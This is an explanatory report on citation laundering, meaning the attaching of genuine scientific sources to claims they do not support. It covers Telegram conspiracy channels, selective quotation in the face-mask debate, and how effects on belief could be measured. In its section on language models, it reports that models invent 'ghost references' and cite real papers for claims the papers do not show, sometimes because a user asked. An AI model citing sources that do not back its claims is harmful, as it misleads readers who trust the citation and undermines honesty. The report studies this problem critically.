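# Citation laundering by language models: real scientific sources attached to false claims

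## What is citation laundering, and how could its effect on readers be measured?

Citation laundering is the practice of attaching a genuine source to a claim it does not support, so that the source's reputation makes the claim seem credible. In an invented example, someone posts "Phone masts destroy the immune system within weeks" with a link to a genuine article in a biology journal. The article describes an experiment in which researchers used radio waves to warm immune cells in a dish, and the cells divided more slowly for an hour. It does not mention masts or people. Readers who don't follow the link see only that the claim has a source, and those who do still find a respectable journal, an abstract and a DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that leads to a published paper).

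Conspiracy channels on the messaging platform Telegram link to scientific journals and repositories. According to Willaert (2024), in *Recontextualized Knowledge and Narrative Coalitions on Telegram*, conspiracy texts imitate the citation practices of conventional scholarship to make their narratives seem credible. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also cite real papers for things the papers do not show, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because a user asked them to. In both cases, people tend to presume that the citation makes the false claim more believable. To test this, a researcher has to define "more believable" and separate the citation's effect from that of the rest of the text.

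### Four kinds of citation

The link under the claim about phone masts could lead to any of four things.

| Kind of citation | What the link leads to | How a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting source | A study of people living near masts that reports the damage claimed | Read the study |
| Misused source | The experiment on warmed cells | Read the study and compare it with the exact claim |
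| Irrelevant source | A paper on corrosion in steel bridges | Read the title |
| Non-existent source | Nothing, because no such paper exists | Search for the title |

Strictly, the bridge paper is also a misused citation, since that term covers any real work that does not support the claim attached to it. It has its own row because readers can spot the mismatch from the title alone. The paper on warmed cells is harder to catch that way because it does concern radio waves and immunity.

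A citation has source support if the cited work, read in context, backs the exact claim. A misused source can come close to doing so. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that says a drug causes a side effect and cites a study that found only an association and included an explicit warning that it could not establish a cause. In another of their examples, an answer gives Ebola's reproduction number (the average number of people whom one patient infects) as 2.0, citing a passage that puts it at around 1.5 to 2.0. Both sources match the topic and names in the claim, so a check for relevance alone would pass both.

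Whether a source supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. A true claim can carry a citation that does not support it, which is why Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore outside truth. A flawed or retracted study may also fully support a false claim, in which case the citation is accurate and the fault lies in the study.

People can also misuse a source without bad intent. *Misplaced trust* (O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021), a set of experiments on belief in pseudoscience, mentions politicians who advocated hydroxychloroquine against COVID-19, perhaps relying on a retracted report in *The Lancet*. But that report had linked the drug to more deaths in hospital, so it could hardly have helped their case.

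It is much easier to check whether a work exists than whether it supports a sentence. In the study behind CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, researchers looked references up in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed as fabricated any that appeared in none of the four. They counted a work found under a wrong identifier as a reference error instead. Their automated system reached a precision of 91%. Databases can't show whether a source supports a claim, so someone has to read the source and judge. When two research assistants independently judged the claims collected by Wang and colleagues, their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement for this kind of task, but careful readers still differed on some cases.

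### How language models cite

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A model that works from its training alone produces references the same way it produces any other sentence, so a reference can have plausible authors and a plausible title even though the paper does not exist. Tay calls this a "ghost reference" in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, and uses "citation unfaithfulness" for a real work that does not support the claim. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in ghost references.

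Many systems now use retrieval, in which a search component finds documents that seem relevant to the user's question and passes their text to the model. The model then writes an answer and attaches links to the documents. The links lead to real pages because the system found those pages before citing them, but the sentences often don't match the pages they cite, for reasons that have to do with how the models work.

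Retrieval therefore changes which failure a reader is likely to meet. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, checked 100 references from academic search tools of this type, such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. The tools almost never invented a paper, because they retrieve real ones and use ordinary code to verify each reference. The remaining faults were small errors in bibliographic details and real papers cited for claims they do not support. Publishers see both failures. Eggleton (2026), head of research integrity at IOP Publishing, lists both fabricated references and valid sources that do not support the claim in *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it*. Unsupportive sources are harder for readers to catch, because the usual advice is to check that the paper exists, and a real paper passes that check.

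### Where the term comes from

The metaphor began in the study of propaganda. In 2012 the communication scholar Adam Klein published a theory of "information laundering", which explained how racist material enters the mainstream. Klein writes in *Hate Speech in the Information Age* that search engines, political blogs and social networks can lend a movement legitimacy through "a borrowed network of associations". The process matches money laundering fairly closely. Criminals place illicit funds in the financial system, layer them by moving them between banks and products, and integrate them into an asset that looks legitimate. The German Marshall Fund's *Online Information Laundering* traces a similar pattern in Russian disinformation. Citation laundering skips the layering step, because the claim appears next to a respectable source from the start and doesn't have to pass through intermediaries.

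"Citation laundering" has no settled meaning. By 2023, Wikipedia's *Information laundering* listed it as a colloquial term for several practices, including hiding a self-citation behind someone else's paper and citing several recent works that all draw on one flawed source. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) use it in a sense close to the second. In their main example, several web pages state that a fictional town dates from 1204, and a model reports the date as widely documented, but every page ultimately relies on one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The pages support the claim but are not independent evidence for it. Wang and colleagues use the term only for citing a related source that is too weak to support the accompanying wording. The definition at the start of this section is closer to theirs but broader, because it also covers the paper on steel bridges.

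The practice is much older than the name. Greenberg, quoted in *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, studied networks of medical citations and found that they can produce "unfounded authority of claims", partly by turning a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Language Log's *Citation crimes and misdemeanors* describes the same practice in popular books and journalism. A writer cites an obscure article for a false claim it has little to do with, and others copy the citation without opening the article.

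### Belief, trust, sharing and spread

*Who Speaks for Science?* offers an explanation of why citation laundering might work on readers, in which trust in science is part of the problem. Special interests target people who trust science but can't tell good science from bad. These people respond to surface signs of science, such as a journal title, the word "study" or a DOI, regardless of the content's quality. This explanation is plausible and predicts an effect on belief, but much of the evidence people bring to the subject concerns something other than belief.

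Four outcomes are easily confused: belief, trust, willingness to share and actual spread. Belief is whether the reader thinks the claim is true. Trust is an attitude towards the author or system, and it can rise without changing belief in a particular claim. For example, a user may come to regard a chatbot as careful because it shows its sources, but still doubt what it says about masts. Willingness to share is an intention. Actual spread is a count of views or forwards, and it depends on the size of a channel's audience, timing and what the platform promotes. Studies of Telegram can count links and forwards, which are strong evidence of circulation but weak evidence of belief, partly because some people forward a post to mock it.

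The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues show how much two of these measures can differ. In the first experiment, 532 people read an article claiming that a government laboratory had created the fictional "Valza virus". They voted on whether the researchers should email the article to students in a current-events class, and 403 voted yes. Then they rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the article was "strong", "probably true", "credible", "convincing" and "plausible", and that it contained "meaningful information". Someone could think the story was nonsense and still vote to send it out as a teaching example. The ratings also mix different measures, because only "probably true" is directly about truth, while most of the other items measure perceived credibility, or how believable the text seems.

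The measured effect also depends on what the cited text is compared with. In the strict sense, the citation effect is the change in belief or trust that comes from adding a citation to an otherwise identical text. Half of O'Brien's participants read a version that quoted university scientists and described their studies, while the other half read a version that quoted activists. If belief differs between the two groups, the scientists may have raised it or the activists may have lowered it, and this comparison can't show which.

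### A test of transfer

Transfer means that the citation effect appears for machine-written text as it does for human-written text. To test it, an experimenter needs four versions of the same false claim, one for each combination of author and citation, and assigns readers to them at random. Let B(author, citation) stand for the average belief in the claim among readers of one version. Then:

- human citation effect = B(human, cited) − B(human, uncited)
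- machine citation effect = B(machine, cited) − B(machine, uncited)

Transfer is complete if the two effects are equal, partial if the machine effect is positive but smaller, and absent if the machine effect is zero. Here are some invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Author | Uncited | Cited | Citation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Machine | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Readers believe machine text 0.2 points less than human text, with or without a citation, and adding a citation raises belief by the same 0.4 points for both. An experimenter who collected only the two cited versions would see 3.2 for the machine against 3.4 for the human and might wrongly conclude that citations do less for machine text, when the same gap exists without them. Cited machine text, at 3.2, is also believed more than uncited human text, at 3.0, so a general distrust of machines would offer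 readers limited protection.

Comparing the effect of citations in human and machine text takes many more readers than detecting the effect in either one. If each reader rates a single text and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, close to the 0.93 that O'Brien and colleagues observed, then 100 readers per version give a 95% margin of error of about 0.28 points on the citation effect in either human or machine text. The margin on the difference between the two effects is about 0.39, because that difference combines the noise of four averages. If such a study found two identical effects of 0.4, it would show that citations raise belief in machine text too, because 0.4 exceeds the 0.28 margin, but the true effects could still differ by up to 0.39 points in either direction. A small study that finds no significant difference between human and machine text is therefore poor evidence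 that the citation effect carries over fully to machine text. Reducing the margin on the difference to 0.1 takes roughly 1,540 readers per version, or more than 6,000 in all.

An experimenter could also vary the kind of citation. If the paper on steel bridges raised belief in the mast claim as much as the paper on warmed cells did, readers would be responding to how scientific the citation looks and hardly at all to what the paper says.

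### Disclosed and undisclosed machine authorship

The word "machine" in the table covers two situations. Someone who asks a chatbot a question knows that a machine wrote the answer, but someone who reads a post on Telegram may not know that the person who posted it had a model write it.

If readers aren't told who wrote a passage, and the human and machine versions have the same words and link, any difference in how readers rate them is due to chance. Findings about the human version then transfer to the machine version almost by definition. It is still unclear whether the text models write and the sources they pick persuade readers as well as the human equivalents do. Testing that requires comparing real model prose with real human prose, where the wording differs.

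When readers know that a chatbot wrote an answer, a citation could affect them less or more than it would in a human author's text. A reader who has heard that chatbots invent references might discount the link, which would make the effect smaller. Another might distrust an answer without a link but be reassured by one, or might assume that the chatbot had checked the page, and either reaction would make the effect larger. Chatbot answers also tend to look different from human posts, with numbered links and an even tone, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of authorship has to keep the text and layout fixed and change only the label that tells readers who wrote it.

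## How often do conspiracy channels on Telegram link to science, and do those posts spread further?

Conspiracy channels on Telegram rarely link to journals, repositories or university websites. In one collection of German protest channels, about 0.7% of the COVID-19 posts with scientific vocabulary contained a link to an academic site. In another German collection, users forwarded posts that sounded scientific two to three times as often as other posts from the same sources. But that comparison covers only ten channels or groups at a time, and the posts differed in much more than their references.

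Telegram has channels, where only the owner and chosen administrators can post to followers, and groups, where members talk to each other. Users can forward posts from public channels and groups into other chats as often as they like. Telegram has no searchable index of public chats, so researchers usually start from a few known ones and add the chats whose posts are forwarded there. Angermaier, Höldrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Schwurbelarchiv* that this method, snowball sampling, tends to miss chats whose posts people rarely forward. Such collections therefore overrepresent material that spreads well.

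### Which websites the channels link to

Willaert used an archive that Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues made public in *The Pushshift Telegram Dataset* (2020). It contains 317 million messages posted between 2015 and 2019 in about 28,000 channels and groups. Almost 13 million of the messages, about 4%, had a web address in their text. Willaert expanded the shortened addresses and reduced each one to its domain, so a link to a particular Elsevier journal became "elsevier.com".

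To separate scholarly sites from the rest, Willaert compared the domains with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of about 249,000 academic sources such as journals, conferences and repositories. This produced a list of 18,494 domains. Of the 24,198 broadcast channels that contained links, Willaert kept the 10,000 with the most links to these domains.

The matches included many recognisably scientific sites. Channels linked to *Nature* and *Science*, the publishers Springer and Wiley, the preprint repository arXiv, and doi.org, which turns a DOI into a paper's web address. They also linked to NASA, Stanford, MIT and the academic networking site ResearchGate.

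But the catalogue also contains sites that few people would call scholarly, because academic works have at some point appeared on them or in them. These were the five catalogue domains that the most channels linked to:

| Domain | Channels linking to it, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Google Docs | 1,182 |
| WordPress | 785 |
| *The Guardian* | 704 |
| *The New York Times* | 626 |
| Google Drive | 626 |

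A Google Docs link counts as a link to a catalogue source whether it leads to a scientific manuscript or a theory about the moon landing, so a count of catalogue links overstates how often channels link to science.

No other catalogue domain reached more channels than these five, so no single journal, publisher or repository appeared in more than 626 of the 10,000 channels, or about 6%. That is low, given that Willaert had picked the channels with the most catalogue links. The share of channels that linked to at least one scientific site could be higher, because different channels may link to different journals.

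### How bibliographic coupling works

Willaert then used a method from bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, to find channels that use the same sources. The number of works that two papers both cite is their bibliographic coupling frequency. If the number is high, the papers probably deal with similar subjects. Willaert applied this measure to Telegram by treating channels as the papers and the domains they link to as the cited works.

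The calculation starts from a table with a 1 wherever a channel links to a source at least once and a 0 everywhere else. Willaert gives this small example:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Source 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To couple two channels, multiply their entries row by row and add up the results:

- Channels 1 and 2: (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 3
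- Channels 1 and 3: (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0

A row adds 1 only if both channels link to that source, so the sum is the number of sources they share.

Before running this on the real data, Willaert dropped all domains outside the catalogue. Willaert also dropped the five domains in the earlier table, since they would have connected large numbers of otherwise unrelated channels. Two channels were then connected if they shared at least two of the remaining domains. The resulting graph had 1,382 channels and 56,338 connections, or about 82 per channel. The other 8,618 channels apparently did not share two domains with any other channel, which again suggests that most channels made little use of these sources.

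Willaert used the Louvain method, an algorithm for finding communities in networks, to sort the connected channels into six main groups, and calls these groups "narrative coalitions". The largest concerns science and technology, and the second largest concerns far-right extremism and antisemitic conspiracy theories. Three others cover Marxism, anarchism and technology; German-language conspiracism, including criticism of vaccines; and Spanish-language feminism and left-wing politics. The last is a mixed set of channels that mostly concern Brazil.

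### What the groupings can tell us about misused sources

The method finds channels that link to the same websites, which is weaker evidence than citing the same research. If one channel links to a paper on bats at nature.com and another links to a paper on lasers there, they share a source. Two channels that both link to *The Washington Post* and the Internet Archive share two sources, because both sites are in the catalogue and Willaert did not remove them. The method would connect them even if neither had ever linked to a scientific paper. Each entry is only 1 or 0, so a single link to a site counts as much as five hundred.

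Willaert inferred each grouping's topic from the shape of the graph and the names of the channels, without reading the messages. Some names leave little doubt, such as those that deny the Holocaust, but the groupings are mixed. The science grouping contains "Mathematics Association" and "astrobiology" as well as a channel for QAnon, the theory that a secret cabal of child abusers conspired against Donald Trump. "Taylor Swift Updates" appears among Marxist and anarchist channels. A Jewish news channel is grouped with antisemitic channels, and a channel whose Spanish name means "feminism is cancer" is grouped with feminist ones. Willaert recognises that opponents may draw on the same sources, so membership of a grouping is poor evidence of what a channel's owner believes.

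The collection also covered more than conspiracy theories. Baumgartner and colleagues started from 124 channels on right-wing extremist politics and 137 on cryptocurrencies, then followed forwarded messages to other channels until they had 27,801. Most of the accounts that users mentioned most often were related to Iran. *TGDataset* (2023), which describes a larger collection, argues that its more varied starting points give a better picture of Telegram as a whole. Willaert notes that the Pushshift archive was not built to study conspiracy theories, and regards the discovery of conspiracy clusters in it as a success for the method. That is fair, but conspiracy channels are only some of the 10,000 channels that the totals cover.

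Willaert's study never compares a message with the page it links to, which is its largest gap as evidence on citation laundering. Its procedure therefore can't distinguish a mathematics channel's link to a new proof it recommends from an antisemitic channel's link to a genetics paper it twists. The study is good evidence that extreme channels link to scientific websites, but it can't show how many of those links are misused citations.

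Willaert also did not study readers. Willaert suggests in the chapter that shared references "might contribute to the impression" that conspiracy narratives are accurate and coherent, which is a reasonable hypothesis about belief but is based on a pattern of links. In a related article in *Radices*, *Knowledge refracted*, Willaert and Meyer (2024) also apply bibliometrics to extreme communities on Telegram. They look more closely at how posters use papers, examining which narratives the channels support with scientific sources and which rhetorical techniques they use to frame them.

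### How often German channels mention science

A post can sound scientific without any link, for instance by mentioning a professor or "a new study". Choi, Schäfer and Yannikos (2024), in *Scientific Appearance in Telegram*, counted such signs in 995 German channels and groups, collected between March 2022 and June 2023. They chose the chats through 15 interviews with experts in journalism and fact-checking, who named important spreaders of disinformation, so this collection is much closer to the subject than the Pushshift archive.

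The researchers searched for DOIs and a short list of terms, including variants and abbreviations such as "Dr." They classified a post with at least one match as having "scientific appearance". Of 7,992,117 posts with content, 279,140 (3.49%) met this criterion.

| Expression | Matches | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 185,566 | 36.60% |
| *Wissenschaft* (science) | 105,425 | 20.79% |
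| *Studie* (study) | 95,392 | 18.81% |
| Professor | 65,607 | 12.94% |
| *Forschung* (research) | 51,089 | 10.08% |
| DOIs | 2,009 | 0.40% |
| PhD | 1,110 | 0.22% |
| *Dipl.* (diploma) | 845 | 0.17% |

Half of the 507,043 matches are titles or degrees. By this measure, a post saying "Dr. Schmidt will speak at the rally on Saturday" has scientific appearance, although it refers to no research. DOIs, the only item on the list that leads to a particular publication, appeared in at most 2,009 posts, or about one post in 4,000.

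That figure underestimates how often people cite papers, because many links to papers contain no DOI. *Evidence in the Service of Dissent*, a study in the *Journal of Science Communication*, examined German far-right and conspiracist channels and those of Querdenken ("lateral thinking"), a movement that protested against the country's COVID-19 measures. From 1,402,461 posts published between late 2019 and the end of 2023, the researchers selected the 126,389 that contained both a COVID-19 term and a science term. They found links to academic sites in 870 of these, or 0.7%.

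Posts linked most often to the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the PubMed database. It was linked in 337 posts, compared with 129 for *Nature*'s website, 93 for the preprint server medRxiv and 70 for *The Lancet*. Only 44 posts linked to doi.org. Addresses at the National Library of Medicine and *Nature* usually contain no DOI, so searching for DOIs would miss most links to those two sites.

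The researchers used broad criteria to select the 126,389 posts. Their science terms included "data", "expert", "laboratory" and "flu", and they deliberately included posts about the wider argument over vaccines and other measures, as well as posts about studies. One of their sample posts is the schedule for a press conference about a criminal complaint against the Swiss medicines regulator. It lists doctors, professors and lawyers by title and links to a YouTube video. With stricter terms, the share of posts with academic links would probably be higher than 0.7%, but the number of such posts would still be small.

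Another sample post does link to research, a paper on *Nature*'s website, and quotes percentages from a supplementary table to argue that vaccinated people are more likely to die after a second infection. To judge whether the paper supports this, a reader would have to open the table and understand which groups it compares. Neither German study checked sources this way for its whole collection. Choi and colleagues did come across retracted papers in their channels and planned to investigate the DOIs further.

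*Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues, 2025) identified the individual papers that Twitter users shared, using data from Altmetric, a service that tracks online mentions of research. It found that 45% of about 1.2 million users who shared science also shared unreliable content. The papers popular with these users were more likely to be preprints, slightly more likely to be retracted, and on average came from journals with less impact. This suggests that people who share misinformation often share science too, and that they lean towards weaker research. The findings don't show that these users misrepresented the papers, and people on Telegram may choose papers differently.

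### Do posts that sound scientific spread further?

To study spread, Choi and colleagues compared how often users forwarded posts with and without scientific appearance in two sets of ten channels or groups. One set was the heaviest posters, which had each published more than 2,920 posts with scientific appearance. The other was science-focused channels, where such posts made up more than 31% of the content. The comparison covers only posts that began in the channel or group, not those forwarded from elsewhere.

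| | Mean forwards, posts with scientific appearance | Mean forwards, other posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest posters | 50.42 | 24.04 | 2.1 |
| Science-focused channels | 454.00 | 154.26 | 2.9 |

The difference goes in the same direction in both sets. The comparison is also between posts from the same sources, so the gap can't arise just because some channels have more followers than others. Choi and colleagues cautiously conclude that looking scientific may influence how posts spread. Even this could be wrong for several reasons.

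Forwards are so uneven that a few of the science-focused channels could dominate the result, since there are only ten. Suppose nine of them averaged 150 forwards for both kinds of post, while the tenth averaged 3,190 for its scientific-looking ones. The ten would then average 454 for scientific-looking posts, even though scientific appearance made no difference in nine of them. Choi and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the spread behind these four averages. They do give the spread for their separate measure of each source's overall reach, where the heaviest posters had a mean of about 10,600 and a standard deviation of about 15,300.

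The two kinds of post also differ in content. In the science-focused channels, the main topics included vaccines, COVID-19, the war in Ukraine and named experts. A vaccine warning may spread because the subject frightens people, and it may mention a doctor because doctors talk about vaccines. Posts with a scientific appearance were more likely to contain emojis and tended to have a more neutral tone.

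Timing could create a gap too. If a channel grows from 1,000 followers in its first year to 10,000 in its second, and its posts always receive one forward per 100 followers, each post gets 10 forwards in the first year and 100 in the second. If 90% of the scientific-looking posts date from the second year but only half of the others do, the scientific-looking posts average 91 forwards and the others 55, even though the references had no effect on forwarding.

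Some evidence suggests that the use of science varies over time. In *Evidence in the Service of Dissent*, about 10% of a typical day's posts combined COVID-19 and science terms. That share was about 0.7 percentage points higher when the day's case count was one standard deviation higher. The effect is small, but a fair comparison of how often posts are forwarded would still have to match them by date.

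The much larger gap between the two sets of sources, 454.00 forwards against 50.42, is even weaker evidence about the effect of references. The heaviest posters published an average of 666 posts a day, and the science-focused channels fewer than two. Followers of a channel that posts twice a day may notice and forward a larger share of its posts. All ten science-focused sources were channels, while half of the heaviest posters were groups, where much of the traffic is conversation.

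How far a post spreads seems to depend a great deal on who posts it. In *Characterizing the Dynamics of Conspiracy-Related German Telegram Conversations during COVID-19*, Höldrich, Angermaier and colleagues (2026) traced forwards among 5,678 channels and groups and found that the top 10% accounted for 94% of all forwarded messages. About three quarters of a message's forwards came within a day. When so few sources produce almost everything that spreads, their owners' habits can look like causes of success. For example, if several of the most popular owners are doctors who sign their posts, "Dr." will correlate with high forward counts whether or not the title persuades anyone.

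Even a real difference in forwards would be weak evidence of what people believe, because people also forward posts to mock them. Choi and colleagues, by contrast, consider the spread of scientific-looking posts a good indicator of their credibility and reputation on Telegram.

### Links that attack their source

Posts that link to a respected institution don't always do so to gain credibility. *Information Pathways and Voids in Critical German Online Communities* (Wehrli, Hartner and colleagues, 2025) compared German posts about COVID-19 vaccination on Telegram and X. Across five topics, an average of 58% of Telegram posts linked to an outside website, compared with 21% on X. Depending on the topic, 11% to 35% of the Telegram posts with such links linked to government sites or large media outlets.

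The researchers then read a sample of 1,200 posts from both platforms to see why people shared these links. Some posts passed on the news without comment, while others added an interpretation or called for people to join a protest. Posters also commonly made accusations, linking to an article or official page to attack its publisher or the people in it. Users cited sources to support a point in a discussion only on X, because followers usually can't reply in a Telegram channel.

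Wehrli and colleagues studied government and media sites, so the mix may be different for journals. Still, a post can link to a vaccine study in order to call its authors corrupt, and a count of academic links would include it. Separating praise from attack automatically is hard. *Evidence in the Service of Dissent* used a language model to label posts as positive, negative or neutral, but even the human annotators agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The paper's appendix also contradicts itself on the model's precision. Its text gives 1.0 for positive posts, while its table gives 0.54 for positive posts and 1.0 for negative ones.

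### Newer collections and missing posts

Willaert's collection ends in 2019 and that of Choi and colleagues ends in 2023, but researchers have since released more material. Angermaier and colleagues prepared an archive of about 63 million messages from 5,807 German channels and groups that discuss conspiracy theories. The archive covers 2015 to August 2022 and contains 12.3 million links to outside websites. The *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset* (2026) covers Telegram from 2020 to 2025 and includes channels with at least 1,000 members that discuss scientific studies.

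Höldrich and colleagues checked the quality of the links in the German archive using scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. Of the links to rated sites, 36.7% led to sites that scored below 60 out of 100, which the researchers class as untrustworthy. The scores measure a site's general reliability, so a link to a misused paper on a reliable site, such as that of *Nature*, would not count towards the 36.7%.

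All of these counts also depend on which posts are still online when researchers collect them. Angermaier and colleagues cite research that found 88% of channel messages were still accessible five days after posting, and 83% after seven months. In groups, the figures were 64% and 52%. The Brazilian researchers also found that channels from earlier studies had disappeared. If people are more likely to delete posts after a fact-checker has exposed a misused source, data collected late will include too few posts that misuse sources.

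References in speech and pictures are also missing. Willaert searched message text for links, and Choi and colleagues searched it for terms, so neither would catch a screenshot of an abstract or a speaker who holds up a journal in a video. Media files make up about a quarter of the messages in the German archive. Angermaier and colleagues transcribed roughly 126,000 hours of its audio and video, so researchers can search the transcripts for studies that people mention only aloud.

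## How can a genuine paper be made to support a false claim?

A writer can misuse a genuine paper without altering a word of it. Quoting one finding and leaving out what the researchers compared is often enough, because readers then assume something the researchers never tested. A writer can also choose which papers to show and which to attack. Some of the most detailed evidence of these practices comes from the dispute over face masks in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

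### The same papers on both sides

In *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues (2023) compared how scientists and popular web pages cited research on masks. They collected about 5.1 million posts from Twitter threads that mentioned masks and replied to US state governors or the mayor of Washington, DC, between March 2020 and April 2021. From these, they took the 194 web addresses that users had shared more than 100 times, and discarded duplicates and pages that did not discuss whether masks work. This left 81 pieces of science communication, including news articles, official guidance, videos and long Twitter threads. Forty were critical of masks, and 41 were favourable or neutral.

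Two researchers recorded every source in these pieces by hand, including papers shown only in a screenshot or mentioned in a video. They found 1,496 citations. For comparison, the team collected 2,426 citations from 77 highly cited scientific articles about masks.

The web pages largely cited the same papers the scientists did. Most anti-mask pages used technical language, such as "statistical significance", and rarely relied on blogs or anecdotes.

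### Quoting half of a result

The most cited paper in both collections was a study by Leung and colleagues of the viruses people breathe out and how well surgical masks hold them back. Pages that favoured masks tended to repeat the main finding from its abstract, that surgical masks "could prevent transmission of human coronaviruses and influenza viruses" from people with symptoms. Anti-mask pages instead quoted a sentence from the discussion, which states that the masks reduced the influenza virus people released "in respiratory droplets, but not in aerosols", the tiny particles that can linger in the air.

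Both quotations are accurate. But someone who knows that COVID-19 spreads through aerosols will probably take the discussion sentence to mean that masks can't stop it. That conclusion assumes that coronavirus aerosols pass through masks because influenza aerosols do, and the abstract's finding also covers coronaviruses. Beers and colleagues call this selective quotation. Pages that quoted only the abstract were selective too, since they left out the influenza aerosols, but they repeated the researchers' own summary of their result.

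### A worked example of deceptive quotation

Long and colleagues reviewed studies that compared N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter fine particles, with surgical masks. They found no lower risk of laboratory-confirmed influenza with the respirators and suggested that surgical masks might be a suitable substitute.

Three anti-mask websites quoted one sentence from this review. It begins "There were no statistically significant differences in preventing laboratory-confirmed influenza", lists three other measures of respiratory illness, and ends "using N95 respirators and surgical masks". The sentence doesn't contain the words "compared with". Someone who hasn't seen the rest of the review can easily read it as a comparison between people who wore masks and people who wore none. The argument then goes like this:

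- **Finding:** N95 respirators and surgical masks did not differ significantly in preventing influenza.
- **Missing premise:** If two masks perform alike, neither is better than no mask.
- **False conclusion:** The review shows that masks don't prevent influenza.

Some invented infection rates show why the missing premise fails.

| Infections per 100 people | No mask | Surgical mask | N95 respirator | Difference between the masks |
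|---|---|---|---|---|
| If both masks work | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| If neither mask works | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A study that compares only the two masks would find no difference between them whether they work equally well or don't work at all, so it can't show whether masks work. Beers and colleagues write that both kinds of mask lower the risk of illness, but that claim also needs evidence from people without masks. It is also uncertain whether the two masks perform equally, because the available studies could miss a small difference.

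Separate research compares wearing masks with not wearing them, and its findings are less clear than pages on either side tended to suggest. According to the Cochrane review *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, observational studies usually found that masks protect people, but these studies have important biases. For example, people who wear masks may also wash their hands more and keep their distance. Two randomised trials of surgical masks during the pandemic found uncertain evidence of a small effect or none. Someone could reasonably cite those trials to argue against mask rules. But citing Long's review to claim that masks don't work would still be a misuse, because the review does not address that question.

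*COVID-19 and Dentistry*, a literature review on preventing infection in dental practices, correctly describes the paper as a comparison between N95 respirators and surgical masks.

### Separating a paper from later work

In 2015 MacIntyre and colleagues published a trial in which hospital workers in Vietnam wore cloth masks, wore medical masks or, in the control group, followed their usual practice. Workers in the cloth-mask group had the most infections. An anti-mask video emphasised that this group did worse even than the control group, whose members, according to the video, could wear a mask occasionally or not at all.

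*Facemask Alternatives in Veterinary Medicine in the Context of COVID-19 Shortages* reports that only two of the control group's 458 members wore no mask, while 53% wore both surgical and cloth masks and 37% wore only surgical ones. An ethics board had ruled out telling nurses to go without masks. The trial is therefore evidence that cloth masks protect hospital staff less well than surgical masks do. Like Long's review, it can't show how either compares with wearing no mask.

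MacIntyre's team revisited the result in 2020 in *Effectiveness of Cloth Masks for Protection*. Participants had received five cloth masks for four weeks and been told to wash them daily. The team suggested that participants may not have washed the masks often enough, or that the masks had become moist and contaminated. Beers and colleagues count at least ten publications over two years in which MacIntyre argued for wearing masks against COVID-19. The 2015 trial still appeared on the television programme *Tucker Carlson Tonight* in 2021, and in a 2022 legal brief that successfully opposed the US mask mandate on public transport.

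MacIntyre's later opinions don't change the trial's data, and people can cite a trial accurately while disagreeing with its author. The omission matters mainly because the later work gives a reason why the trial's result might not apply elsewhere. Wearing a freshly washed mask on a short shopping trip is different from wearing a damp one through a nursing shift.

### Collecting papers and attacking the rest

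A page can also mislead readers while describing each of its sources correctly. To see which papers appeared together, Beers and colleagues linked two papers whenever at least three articles or web pages cited both. The papers that scientists cited fell into groups by field, such as the physics of mask materials or the epidemiology of COVID-19. The papers that web pages cited fell into two main groups by stance, one for masks and one against.

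The anti-mask group included papers with favourable or mixed results that pages had presented as negative. But it also included a trial by Jacobs and colleagues that did not show that masks protected health workers from colds. A page could quote that trial accurately and still mislead readers about the research as a whole.

Supporters of masks also collected papers according to the position they seemed to support. A pseudonymous Twitter user posted a list of 70 papers as evidence for wearing masks. The list included a 2016 meta-analysis of N95 respirators and surgical masks, but an anti-mask page cited the same meta-analysis as showing no benefit.

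On many pages, writers also told readers to disregard papers from the other side. Beers and colleagues counted a citation as negative if the writer criticised the paper's methods or conclusions, or argued that people had misinterpreted it.

| Who cited the papers | Negative citations |
|---|---|
| Scientists | 1.3% |
| Neutral or pro-mask pages | 4% |
| Anti-mask pages | 9% |

One anti-mask page had a section called "Popular Mask Effectiveness Studies That Ignore Real World Conditions", which listed pro-mask papers and their supposed flaws. Such criticism can be fair. Scientists also criticised MacIntyre's trial four times and a prominent pro-mask review three times, mostly over methods. The percentages also cover different things, because a page that warned against misreadings of MacIntyre's trial counted as citing it negatively. One researcher made all these judgements.

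To estimate exposure, the researchers added up, for each paper, how often users had shared the pages that cited it favourably. The totals were 124,000 shares for papers in the anti-mask group and 76,000 for those in the pro-mask group. Each share counts once for every paper in the group that the page cites, so a page shared 500 times that cites ten of them adds 5,000 to the group's total. Pages with long reference lists therefore weigh more. Pages that favoured masks accounted for 23% of the citations to papers in the anti-mask group.

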